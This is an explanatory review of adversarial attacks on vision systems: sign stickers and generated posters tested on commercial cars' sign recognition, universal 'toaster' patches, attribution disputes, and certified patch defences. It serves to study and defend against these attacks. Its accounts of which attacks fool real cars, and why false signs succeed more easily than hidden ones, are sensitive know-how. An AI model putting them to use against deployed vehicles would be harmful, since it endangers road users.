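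They rebuilt three published attacks that aim to hide a sign, including the Eykholt team's stickers for detectors. They designed each attack on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, then printed the results and tested them on the cars' own software as a black box. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun, and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign.

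Three attacks, two design models and five sign-recognition functions made 30 combinations, of which two succeeded. The Eykholt attack designed on Faster R-CNN and an attack called SIB designed on YOLO v5 both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three passes. That car still recognised altered speed limit signs, and the other three cars recognised every altered sign. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs.

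| Function | Cars with it | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Speed limits | 3 | 18 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors in the original papers. The published rates were poor predictors of whether an attack would fool a particular car. The Eykholt stickers fooled one car completely, despite having the lowest published transfer rate of the three attacks, 18.9%. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, although the paper that introduced it had reported success on a commercial car.

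Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate looks high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, while they tested only one model from each of four. They also made only three passes per combination, though earlier tests made just one.

### How sign memory changes the odds

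While investigating why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars store a sign after detecting it. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars kept a stop sign on the display until they had passed its position, and displayed a speed limit only when they reached the sign's position. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

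Eykholt and colleagues had expected a real system to decide by the majority of frames, so an attack would succeed if the system missed the sign in most of them. But if a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attack that hides the sign must work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of frames, 20 frames matter, and the frames are independent. An attack that hides the sign would hide it in all 20 frames with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that makes the system see a false sign would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.1²⁰, which is practically 1. Even if a false sign fooled the system in only 10% of frames, that probability would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

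Wang and colleagues' own formulas have the same form but count stretches of road instead of frames. If the system needs time t to register a sign and the car travels at speed v, it covers a distance of v × t in that time. A sign visible from distance d therefore gives the system m = d/(v × t) chances. When the attack succeeds at the same rate f in every stretch,

hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ

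a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f at 0.9 and m at 20, these give the same 12% and near certainty. Whether 20 is a realistic number of chances depends on t. The parked-car tests showed that one second is long enough to store a sign, but not how much less would do. Here is the calculation for a car travelling at 30 mph past a sign visible from 30 metres, with the attack still succeeding 90% of the time:

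| Time needed to register a sign | Chances | Hidden throughout | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.2 | 79% | 99.4% |
| 0.11 seconds | 20 | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 seconds | 45 | 0.9% | nearly 100% |

So the 12% could be far too low or too high for a given car. The advantage of false signs is much more certain, because they succeed more than 99% of the time in every row.

The assumption of independence also makes an unbroken run of successes seem less likely than it is, because neighbouring frames look alike and so successes and failures tend to come in runs. The car that missed the stop sign did so on all six passes with the two successful attacks. If each pass had a 12% chance, that would be almost impossible, so those patterns must have worked on that car at practically every distance.

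More often, an attack works poorly at some distances. Wang and colleagues tested the Eykholt stickers on the detector they were designed for and measured success at different distances. The stickers hid the sign in all frames from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. The average success rate was 57%. When the researchers allowed for sign memory, averaging over several speeds and values of t, the rate fell to 6.6%. The rate for SIB fell from 87% to 45%.

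Accounting for sign memory can also reverse which of two attacks is more successful. On the model it was designed for, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its false-sign attack. With sign memory, the false-sign attack succeeded 88% of the time and the hiding attack 45%.

However, sign memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. One of the two cars that recognised stop signs showed no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. Its detector may differ from the ones the researchers used to design the attacks.

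UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025) quoted Wang as saying that memory makes spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". The announcement also gives the impression that the team made commercial cars detect false signs, but the team tested the cars only on hiding signs. The paper's results for false signs came from publicly available detectors.

### DiffSign and posters that pass for signs

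In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues tested false signs on cars. Their attack, DiffSign, uses a diffusion model, a program that generates a picture from random noise and a written description. The attacker adjusts the noise until a detector labels the picture as, say, a stop sign. The adjustments also keep the picture close to a description of something else, such as a painted ghost, and discourage the word STOP from appearing. The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square.

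The researchers drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a children-crossing sign. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of passes. In separate outdoor tests on a publicly available detector, the stop-sign poster fooled the detector in 85% of frames in sunshine and 48% at night. These results fit the prediction that false signs are the easier attack, but tests on two cars can't show how widely it holds.

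DiffSign reverses the case of the stickered stop sign, because its poster is meant to make the detector find a sign where people see none. Ma and colleagues asked 121 participants whether each picture contained a real sign of the given type. For an ordinary sign 90% said yes, and for the DiffSign pictures 21% did, so some of what the detector counted as evidence for a sign evidently counted for people too.

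The study also included pictures from an earlier image-generator attack. Participants saw a real sign 68% of the time when these pictures contained the word STOP and 26% of the time when they did not. In the second part of the study, 41% of participants thought the DiffSign pictures were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% to 14% for two older attacks that used coloured noise.

To find out which features matter, Ma and colleagues generated adversarial stop signs, each missing one feature. They showed the signs to 100 people and ran a detector on them. The table gives the share of people's answers that identified a stop sign, and the share of images in which the detector did.

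| Missing feature | People | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All of these | 16% | 54% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that people rely most on the text, while detectors rely more on shape and colour. The claim about people is well supported, although their answers were also far below 90% when only the shape or colour was missing.

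The second half is less well supported. There were only three pictures of each kind, and the researchers had optimised all of them to fool a detector. The detector still found a stop sign in 54% of images when shape, colour, text and pattern were all gone, so other features of the pictures must have caused much of its response. The results of the earlier attack are also evidence against it, since across eight detectors its pictures succeeded 46% of the time with the word STOP and 15% without it. Detectors apparently do use the word, or something that tends to come with it, but an attacker can make up for its absence more easily when trying to fool a detector than when trying to fool a person.

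### Newer attacks on real signs

Some recent sign attacks are invisible to people. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) display patterns in near-infrared light, which cameras can record, and fool sign classifiers from up to 20 metres away. Drivers aren't affected simply because they can't see the patterns, so the attack is not evidence of how people weigh a cue they can see.

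In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a program that finds the outline of a sign and fills a thin ring along its edge with a visible pattern, so that the number or arrow in the middle stays readable. The ring takes up less than 10% of the picture on average. In digital tests on four classifiers, the best success rates ranged from 80% to 92%. If a driver can still read every part of the sign that carries its meaning, a classifier that changes its answer must be giving a lot of weight to the border.

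Ji and colleagues also tried to match the ring to the sign's colours and texture. They measured how well it blended in by comparing images numerically, not by asking viewers. Their ring scored 0.929 on structural similarity, while a small square patch made with Brown and colleagues' method scored higher, at 0.959. That patch is a conspicuous square of bright noise, so such scores are a poor substitute for asking people what they notice or what the sign says.

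The original idea still works on newer networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars, made with the Eykholt team's method, that covered about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign. Four networks, two of them transformers, classified photographs taken from four distances of up to 4.6 metres and labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After the researchers trained the same four designs with help from a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, the number rose to 12. They had not designed the bars against the tested networks, so an attacker who could inspect the improved networks might well do better.

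## A toaster sticker and a noise patch that leave the object uncovered

Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues placed the pattern beside the object, leaving the whole object in view, and the classifier still gave the label that the attacker had chosen. These results answer a possible objection to the attacks that use eyeglass frames or stickers on signs, which is that they mainly hide the parts of the face or sign that the network needs to classify it.

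### A patch for any scene

Sharif and colleagues designed their frames for a particular wearer, and Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for a particular sign. Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that anyone could download, print and put next to anything, so they could not design it around one photograph.

They defined a function A(p, x, l, t), which resizes and rotates the patch p according to t and pastes it into the photograph x at location l. They then searched for the patch that maximises

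average over x, l and t of log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

Here ŷ is the target class and P is the probability that the classifier gives it. During the search, the program pastes the current patch into different photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and uses the gradient to adjust the patch's colours to make the target more probable.

The logarithm penalises complete failures heavily. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% in nine placements out of ten and 0.1% in the tenth, while another gives it 80% in all ten. The first has the higher average probability, 89% against 80%, but its average logarithm is −0.70, compared with −0.22 for the second. The search would therefore select the second patch, which works in all ten placements.

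The photograph keeps changing, so a pattern that relied on one background would fail on most others. The patch itself must therefore contain whatever makes the classifier output "toaster".

### The banana and the real toaster

Brown and colleagues used five networks trained on ImageNet: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They designed some patches on a single network and others on all five together. To test each patch at each size, they pasted it at random positions into 400 photographs. Karmon and colleagues estimated from the published curves that a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time on networks used in its design. In a picture 299 pixels wide, that is a square about 95 pixels wide.

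The best-known demonstration used a printed sticker. VGG16 was shown a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table, and labelled it "banana" with 97% probability. After the researchers put the sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% probability. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to design the sticker.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers pasted a picture of a real toaster into photographs in the same way, and it worked far less well than the patches. A toaster picture of the same size hides just as much of the scene, so hiding cannot explain the difference. The result also weakens a more generous explanation of the error, that the classifier reports a toaster because the scene now contains something like one. If that fully explained the error, the picture of a real toaster should have worked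 at least as well as the patches.

The control is limited, though, because Brown and colleagues optimised the patch but describe only one toaster picture and did not search for the most effective one. A small, tilted toaster may also look unlike the toasters in the training photographs. Searching through many toaster pictures might therefore narrow the gap between the photograph and the patch.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because an image classifier must give each image a single label. To do this, the network must learn to pick out the most salient item, and they believe the patch is "much more salient" than real objects. They expected a detector, which can label several objects, to report a toaster where the patch was without changing its labels for the rest of the scene.

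Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, offer some support for this prediction. They rebuilt an earlier attack meant to make a detector identify the patch as a particular object. The detector often detected that object with high confidence but still detected the other objects.

They also designed a patch to make the YOLOv3 detector miss every other object in the image. Placing the patch at random positions cut the detector's mean average precision from 40.9% to 7.2%. This score combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it boxes and labels them. A printed version made the detector miss objects that the patch did not touch, though it had less effect on distant objects and failed to hide those detected with the most confidence. Having to choose one label per image may help explain why a classifier mislabels an image with the toaster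 sticker, but it can't explain why a detector, which can report many objects, misses the others.

### Disguising the sticker

Brown and colleagues also tried to make the patch less conspicuous to people. They limited it to the shape of a peace sign and added an L2 penalty for differing from a tie-dye pattern. The disguised patches kept much of their effect but had to be larger to work as well as undisguised ones. Karmon and colleagues estimated from the curves that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to match an undisguised one covering 10%.

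This drawback suggests that the conspicuous colours help the attack and are not just careless design. A patch filling 35% of the image would also often cover part of the object, so the disguised versions provide less evidence about whether an attack works with the object in full view.

### How much hiding contributes

Random placement creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because some of the patches in the 400-image tests must have landed on the object. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, reports results that help estimate how much this matters. He rebuilt the toaster attack on VGG-19, ResNet-101 and Inception v3, again with 400 photographs. He then painted over the patch with a program that fills a hole using the colours around its edge. This removes the pattern but does not restore the part of the scene behind it. The table gives the range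 across the three networks, with the attack's confidence threshold set at 90%.

| Share of image covered | Patch fooled the network | Network recovered after painting over |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20–55% | 92–100% |
| 5% | 56–68% | 91–95% |
| 10% | 80–91% | 75–90% |
| 25% | 100% | 59–66% |

Painting over a small patch nearly always restored the original label, so small patches hid little that mattered for classification. When patches covered a quarter of the image, the networks still misclassified more than a third of the photographs after the pattern was painted over. Hiding part of the image therefore contributes a good deal to attacks with very large patches. The banana photograph, in which the sticker leaves the banana uncovered, is more informative than a success rate at that size.

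Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, compared patch positions. They used a separate program to find the object in each photograph, then placed a patch over it that covered 5% of the image. This changed ResNet-50's label in 46% of photographs, compared with 39% for random positions. For ResNet-18, the figures were 63% and 57%. Covering the object therefore added only six or seven percentage points. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of hiding the object, because some of the random positions were also on it.

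*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) reports the strongest result for a patch meant to leave the object uncovered. The researchers placed a patch covering 8.2% of the image in the top left corner, to avoid overlapping the main object, and fitted it to each photograph and to a randomly chosen wrong label. Across 50,000 photographs, VGG19 gave that label 99.98% of the time. Some objects do extend into the corner, but far too few to account for that rate.

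### Networks the attacker has not seen

An attacker rarely knows which network a camera uses. Brown and colleagues therefore designed a patch on four of their networks and tested it on the fifth. The patch still worked much better than the toaster picture. However, VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same design, so the test was easier than it looks if either was the fifth network.

The patch also had some effect on Demitasse, a commercial image-recognition app for phones, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Sharif and colleagues had restricted their frames to printable colours, but Brown and colleagues did not do this with the patch, and they suspect that this omission weakened it. They also advised readers who printed the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

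Later tests found that a chosen label transfers poorly. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, designed ten patches on three older networks: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Each patch covered about 5% of the image and had its own target, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They pasted each one into 5,000 photographs, shifting and rotating it at random. These are the results for five of the networks they tested:

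| Network | Used in design | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Target label with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on faint adversarial examples | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

On MobileNet, the patches caused many errors but rarely made the model choose the target label. Some of those errors may come from clutter or hidden parts of the object, and some from the pattern. Pintor and colleagues also tried patches with random patterns, which did less damage than the optimised ones, so the pattern does contribute. On Inception v3, the target label was among the five highest-scoring classes 31.7% of the time, about three times as often as it ranked first, so the patch often raised the target's score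 without making it the highest.

These patches are smaller than the 10% that Brown and colleagues needed, and Pintor and colleagues used only 20 photographs to design each one. A stronger attacker could do better. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) describes a program that generates a patch for a particular photograph and a chosen target class. It reports a high rate of success at producing that class on networks the attacker has no access to, including vision transformers, which divide a picture into tiles and combine information across them. But that attack requires the photograph in advance, whereas the toaster sticker has to work in scenes its designers never saw.

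### Noise in the corner

Karmon and colleagues wanted to study classifiers' blind spots more than to develop a practical attack, so they tried to make the patch as small as possible. They attacked Inception v3 with a 42-by-42-pixel patch, which covered just under 2% of the 299-by-299-pixel image. They placed it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object.

Their search maximises the difference between two logits,

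M(target) − M(highest-scoring other class)

where M is a class's logit. Brown and colleagues' objective only rewards a higher probability for the target. Rewarding both changes separately gives the search two routes to the same result. Take the earlier example, in which "banana" has a logit of 9 and "toaster" has 4. A patch that can only raise the toaster logit must add more than 5, but one that also affects the banana logit can add 3 to the first and take 3 from the second. Karmon and colleagues used logits because softmax makes every class's probability depend on all the others, and they found that separating the classes made the search faster.

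Karmon and colleagues also distinguished between noise in the "image domain" and noise in the "network domain". In the image domain, the program kept every pixel within the range that an image file can store by resetting any value outside it to the nearest limit after each step. In the network domain, it set no limits on the values. No camera, screen or printer can produce a network-domain patch, and they compare it to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye.

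In the first experiment, they fitted unrestricted noise to one photograph, one corner position and one target at a time. In the second, they made a movable patch for each of 14 targets, changing the photograph and the position at every step, and then placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. The table shows how often the target reached a probability of 90%, how often it was the top label, and how often the original label was lost.

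| Patch | Pixel values | Target at 90% or more | Target is top label | Original label lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one photograph | Unrestricted | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Movable | Unrestricted | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Movable | Valid | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

The paper also gives the first figure as 75 out of 100, so it is best read as roughly three-quarters. The last row matters most for comparisons with people, because a person can look at those images on a screen. A patch in a corner, covering 2% of the picture, made the classifier output the label it was designed to produce about three times in four.

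Unrestricted pixel values can make an attack look much stronger than it is. Lee and Kolter found the same with detectors, where their own attack reduced average precision to 0.05% without limits on pixel values and to 7.2% with them. The two tests also differed in that the unrestricted patch stayed in one place at one size, while the other moved around.

When a patch fitted to one photograph was shifted by a single pixel, the classifier returned to the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed in another photograph unless the researchers moved a wide border of the original picture with it. A small picture of the target would still work after a one-pixel shift, so these patches must work in some other way, probably in combination with the exact pixels around them.

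The movable patches were much more robust. Karmon and colleagues tried the unrestricted ones at every second pixel across each test image, and on average the target class reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions. In the bottom right corner, it reached that level in only 43% of photographs. If the two sets of photographs were similar, the corner was unusually hard to attack from. Part of the difference may come from positions where the patch covered the object.

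Success also varied with the target and the photograph. On pictures of bananas, the valid-pixel patch for "baseball" gave its target an average probability of 98%, compared with 6% for the "volcano" patch. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball's local details, such as its stitching, are easier to fit into a small square than the overall shape of a volcano. On pictures of academic gowns, 13 of the 14 patches gave their targets an average probability of no more than 2%. A movable patch therefore doesn't work on every scene, though there were too few photographs of each class to show which classes are generally resistant.

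### Resemblance to the target

Karmon and colleagues noticed that many of their movable patches looked a little like miniature versions of the target. They could make out fur, eyes, beaks and overall shapes, especially in patches with valid pixel values. They also wrote that Brown and colleagues' patches somewhat resemble their targets, though Brown and colleagues do not comment on this. Lee and Kolter describe the toaster sticker as a "deep net toaster" that may not look like a toaster to people.

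These are the impressions of researchers who already knew each pattern's intended label, and only tests with other viewers can show how much resemblance people see. If the patches contain pieces of the target, the classifier's answer is less arbitrary than it seems. But visible resemblance can't be the main source of the patches' strength, because a photograph of a toaster looks more like a toaster than any of them do, and it fooled the networks less often.

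### The dispute over salience

Brown and colleagues did not test their explanation about salience. Karmon and colleagues tried to test it by finding which pixels would have to change to undo the attack. They took an image that the network had misclassified because of a patch and changed all its pixels in small steps along the gradient. In one version, the steps raised the score of the original class, and in the other they lowered the score of the target class. They stopped when the label changed and added up how much each pixel had moved. If the network was responding mainly to the patch, they expected most of the change to fall there.

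The changes that restored the correct label often fell mainly outside the patch. When a patch made the network label a sports car "iPod" with 98% probability, the steps that restored "sports car" mostly altered the front of the car and its surroundings. Lowering the score for "iPod" also left the patch almost unchanged. In other images, such as a killer whale labelled "baseball", the changes fell both on the patch and outside it.

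To measure this more generally, Karmon and colleagues applied each of the 28 movable patches, 14 with valid values and 14 without, to 100 photographs. For each resulting map, they found the 42-pixel square with the most change and checked whether it overlapped the patch at all. They measured change both by the strongest single pixel and by the total over the square.

| Pixel values | Overlap, by strongest pixel | Overlap, by total |
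|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.4–0.5% | 0.13–0.15% |
| Valid | 0.6–0.7% | 5.2–5.4% |

They concluded that the network does not recognise the patch as the source of the error. However, a randomly placed 42-pixel square would overlap a patch in the corner by chance about 2.7% of the time, because 42 × 42 of its 258 × 258 possible positions overlap the patch. Most of the reported percentages are well below that. But for valid-pixel patches, measured by total change, the patch was the most active area about twice as often as chance would predict. The count also includes photographs on which the patch failed to produce its target, and Karmon and colleagues do not report separate results for those.

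### What a gradient map can establish

A gradient covers only small changes to the image as it stands, so it does not measure what the score would have been without the patch. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a function of one input,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 0 when x is 0, rises to 1 when x reaches 1, and then stays flat. If x is 2, the whole output of 1 is due to x, but the gradient is zero because a small change in x makes no difference.

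A patch could determine a label in the same way, by pushing some part of the network so far that small changes to the patch no longer matter. This would be most likely with unrestricted pixel values, which fits the finding that the maps located those patches least often. But Karmon and colleagues did not test for this effect.

Their first kind of repair also doesn't show whether the patch caused the error. Changing the car may be the easiest way to make the network output "sports car" even if the patch did cause the error, just as adding weight to one side of a balance can level it even if a heavy weight on the other side tipped it.

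Other kinds of map have highlighted the patch itself. Hayes used guided backpropagation, which traces influence backwards through the network and discards negative signals at each layer. On VGG-19, he found dense clusters around the patches, and he built a defence that covers such clusters. When the patches covered 2% of the image and the confidence threshold was 90%, the defence recovered from 98% of attacks with Karmon and colleagues' method and 96% with the toaster patch. It also made VGG-19 mislabel 12% of clean images, because dense clusters sometimes fell on ordinary objects.

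That does not settle the dispute either, because guided backpropagation can produce convincing maps that reveal little about the network. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, describe earlier checks in which the method's maps stayed much the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Such maps may partly reflect sharp edges in the picture, and patches have many of these. Hayes's defence shows that his maps could locate patches, but not that they measured the patches' influence.

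Plain gradients pass that check but can highlight the wrong area. Shah and colleagues made each image by stacking two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten digit that determined the correct label and one with a meaningless square. Standard networks' gradients highlighted the meaningless block as well as the digit, apparently because that position held the digit in other images. A similar effect might partly explain the activity around the sports car in Karmon and colleagues' maps.

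The way researchers summarise a map also affects what they find. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021), in *Jujutsu*, averaged gradients over several noisy copies of an image and looked for the patch at the strongest point, but this point sometimes fell on an ordinary part of the object. When they averaged each point with its neighbours before picking the strongest, the patch stood out because it contained many fairly strong points close together. Karmon and colleagues likewise found much more overlap in their valid-pixel results when they used totals than when they used single pixels.

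Subramanya and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on images where they knew what had caused the network's answer. Grad-CAM combines activity in a late layer of the network with gradients to make a heatmap of the areas that support a label. Only a patch in the corner had been changed, so the patch must have caused the switch to the target label. With ordinary adversarial patches, 76% of the heat fell on the patch, which covered 8.2% of the image. This result fits Brown and colleagues' claim. Subramanya and colleagues then designed patches to fool the network while keeping the heat elsewhere. These still produced the target label 78% of the time, but only 7% of the heat fell on them, slightly less than if it had been spread evenly over the image.

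A map can therefore miss a patch that certainly caused the error, so an unhighlighted area is only weak evidence that the area played no part. The trick does not explain Karmon and colleagues' results, because they did not design their patches to avoid detection.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a related limit for another family of methods, which divide the change in a network's output among the input features so that the shares add up to the total. This family includes integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for moderately complex networks, these shares can be no better than random guesses for predicting how the network will behave. They found that running the network repeatedly on altered inputs can work better, provided the researcher first specifies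 exactly what they want to know.

It is easy to test whether a patch caused a label. Hayes painted over the patch and usually got the original label back. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman cut out the suspicious area and pasted it into an unimportant part of another picture. If the second picture received the same label as the first, they concluded that the area contained an adversarial patch. Both tests change the suspected cause and show the effect on the label, which a gradient map can't do.

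On that evidence, Brown and colleagues were right that the patch can dominate the decision. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, also found unusually strong activity inside networks at the patch's position, including for patches made with Karmon and colleagues' method. But Karmon and colleagues' maps show that the network still responds to changes in the car or the whale, so Brown and colleagues overstated this when they wrote that patches make classifiers "ignore the other items in the scene".

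## How one small region outweighs the rest of the image

Hayes's test of painting over the patch left little doubt that a small region can decide a classifier's answer. How it does so depends on how the network combines information from different parts of a picture. Most convolutional networks average this information, while transformers weight it. Transformers compute the weights separately for each picture, so a patch can influence the weights too.

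### Adding up the evidence

A convolutional network passes a picture through many layers of small filters and ends with a coarse grid. For a picture 224 pixels wide, ResNet-50's final grid has 49 cells, in 7 rows of 7. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describes the part of the picture around it. The network averages the 49 lists, and its last layer multiplies the average by learned weights to produce the logits.

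Both of these steps are linear, so their order makes no difference, as Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out. If hᵢ is the list for cell i, W the weights and b a constant,

W · (average of hᵢ) + b = average of (W · hᵢ + b)

The right-hand side gives every cell its own logits, and the logits of the whole picture are simply their average.

Suppose that twenty cells contain parts of a banana and each contributes 10 to the banana score, for a total of 200. A sticker fills two other cells, which each contribute 150 to the toaster score, for a total of 300. If nothing else contributes, averaging over all 49 cells gives "banana" a logit of 4.1 and "toaster" a logit of 6.1, which makes toaster nearly eight times as probable. Two cells can outweigh twenty because averaging does not limit how much each cell can contribute.

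Now cap every contribution at 10. The banana cells still add up to 200, but the sticker can add only 20, whatever its pattern.

Karjauv tested whether the cells still contain evidence for the right class when the overall label is wrong. The test used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. ResNet-50 labelled 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% at least one cell gave the right class its highest logit. For the best of five networks, the figures were 23.3% and 56.9%. Requiring only one correct cell among dozens is a lenient test, and these photographs contain no patches. Even so, the result fits the banana example, in which the right evidence is present but is outweighed when the cells are averaged.

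### How far a patch reaches

In most networks, the sticker affects many more than the two cells assumed in the example, because each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is much larger than the cell itself. A filter three pixels wide combines a pixel with its two neighbours. A second filter of the same width combines three of those results, so it covers five pixels, and each further layer adds at least two more. ResNet-50 also reduces the resolution between some layers, so its later filters span more of the original picture. Each cell in its final grid has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the picture.

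In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by attacking ResNet-50 with a patch covering 3% of each picture and working out which label each cell would have given on its own. ImageNette, in the second row, has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of very small pictures.

| Pictures | Cells wrong, no patch | Cells wrong, with patch | Pictures mislabelled, with patch |
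|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNette, the patch changed the label of a further 41% of cells, or about 20 cells on a grid of 49. The patch itself is only as large as one and a half cells.

The ImageNet row also shows that ResNet-50 can label most ordinary photographs correctly even though most of its cells would be wrong on their own. Presumably the wrong cells predict many different classes, so they do little to outweigh the correct class. A patch makes many cells predict the same wrong class.

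A patch influences some cells more than others, because each cell depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges. But Xiang and colleagues also found that the patches produced extremely large scores for the wrong class, much like the 150s in the example. These large scores fit the strong activity that Yu and colleagues found, and they give a concrete meaning to Brown and colleagues' claim about salience.

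### Discarding the strongest region

PatchGuard is a defence that limits both the patch's reach and the size of its contribution, so it also serves as a test of the explanation. To limit the reach, Xiang and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with BagNet, a similar network in which many of the three-pixel filters are only one pixel wide. The version they mainly used has receptive fields 17 pixels wide and a final grid of 26 by 26 cells. If a patch is p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and neighbouring cells s pixels apart, the patch can influence a block of cells at most w cells wide, where

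w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A square patch covering 2% of the picture is about 32 pixels wide, and BagNet's cells are 8 pixels apart, so w is 6. The patch can influence at most 36 of the 676 cells. For ResNet-50, whose cells are 32 pixels apart, the formula gives 17, but its whole grid is only 7 cells wide.

PatchGuard limits the contribution separately for each class. It sets any negative scores for the class to zero, slides a window of w by w cells over the grid and finds the position with the most evidence for that class. It then discards the scores inside the window and adds up the rest. The class with the highest remaining total becomes the label. With a window that covers two cells, PatchGuard labels the banana example correctly. "Toaster" loses both of its cells and falls to 0, while "banana" loses 20 and keeps 180.

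PatchGuard guarantees that even a perfect pattern cannot raise the toaster score above what the rest of the picture supplies. Let t be the toaster evidence outside the patch's window and e the amount the attacker puts inside it. PatchGuard discards the window with the most toaster evidence. That window must contain at least e, so the remaining total is at most t + e − e = t.

The attacker can still cover up banana evidence, and PatchGuard then discards a second window of it. In the example, this leaves at least 200 − 20 − 20 = 160 for "banana" and nothing for "toaster". If the right class wins this worst-case comparison against every other class, wherever the patch is, PatchGuard certifies the picture. This means that no single patch up to the assumed size can change the label, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The calculation requires the clean picture and its true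 label, so researchers can use it to count the safe pictures in a test set but not to certify a new photograph.

| Accuracy | ImageNette | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 99.6% | 76.1% |
| BagNet, no defence | 95.9% | 56.5% |
| PatchGuard, clean pictures | 95.0% | 54.6% |
| PatchGuard, certified against a 2% patch | 86.7% | 26.0% |

PatchGuard certifies most pictures on ten easy classes with a modest loss of accuracy, but on a thousand classes it gets little more than half of the clean pictures right. Nearly all of that loss comes from the narrow receptive fields, which lower accuracy by 19.6 percentage points before any masking. PatchGuard discards the strongest region of every picture, attacked or not, but this lowers accuracy by only another 1.9 points, so most photographs apparently contain enough evidence to be classified without that region.

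*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) isolates the effect of masking by comparing a version of PatchGuard, rebuilt on a vision transformer, with and without the masking step. For each picture, the test found the shortest list of top guesses certain to include the right label. With patches 32 pixels wide, one guess was enough for the median picture in both versions. The list grew to all 1,000 classes, which is no guarantee at all, once patches were 48 pixels wide without masking and 80 pixels wide with it.

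### What a cap costs

A simpler defence leaves every region in the total and caps its contribution, as in the banana example. Clipped BagNet, which came before PatchGuard, replaces each cell's score u with

tanh(0.05u − 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 60 becomes 0.96 and a score of 150 becomes almost exactly 1, so the attacker gains very little from the higher score. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, Clipped BagNet certified only 7.1% of pictures, with a clean accuracy of 49.5%. It did worse than PatchGuard on both measures, partly because the patch keeps a capped contribution from every cell it reaches. PatchGuard's network also had special training to improve the certificates, so masking can't take all the credit.

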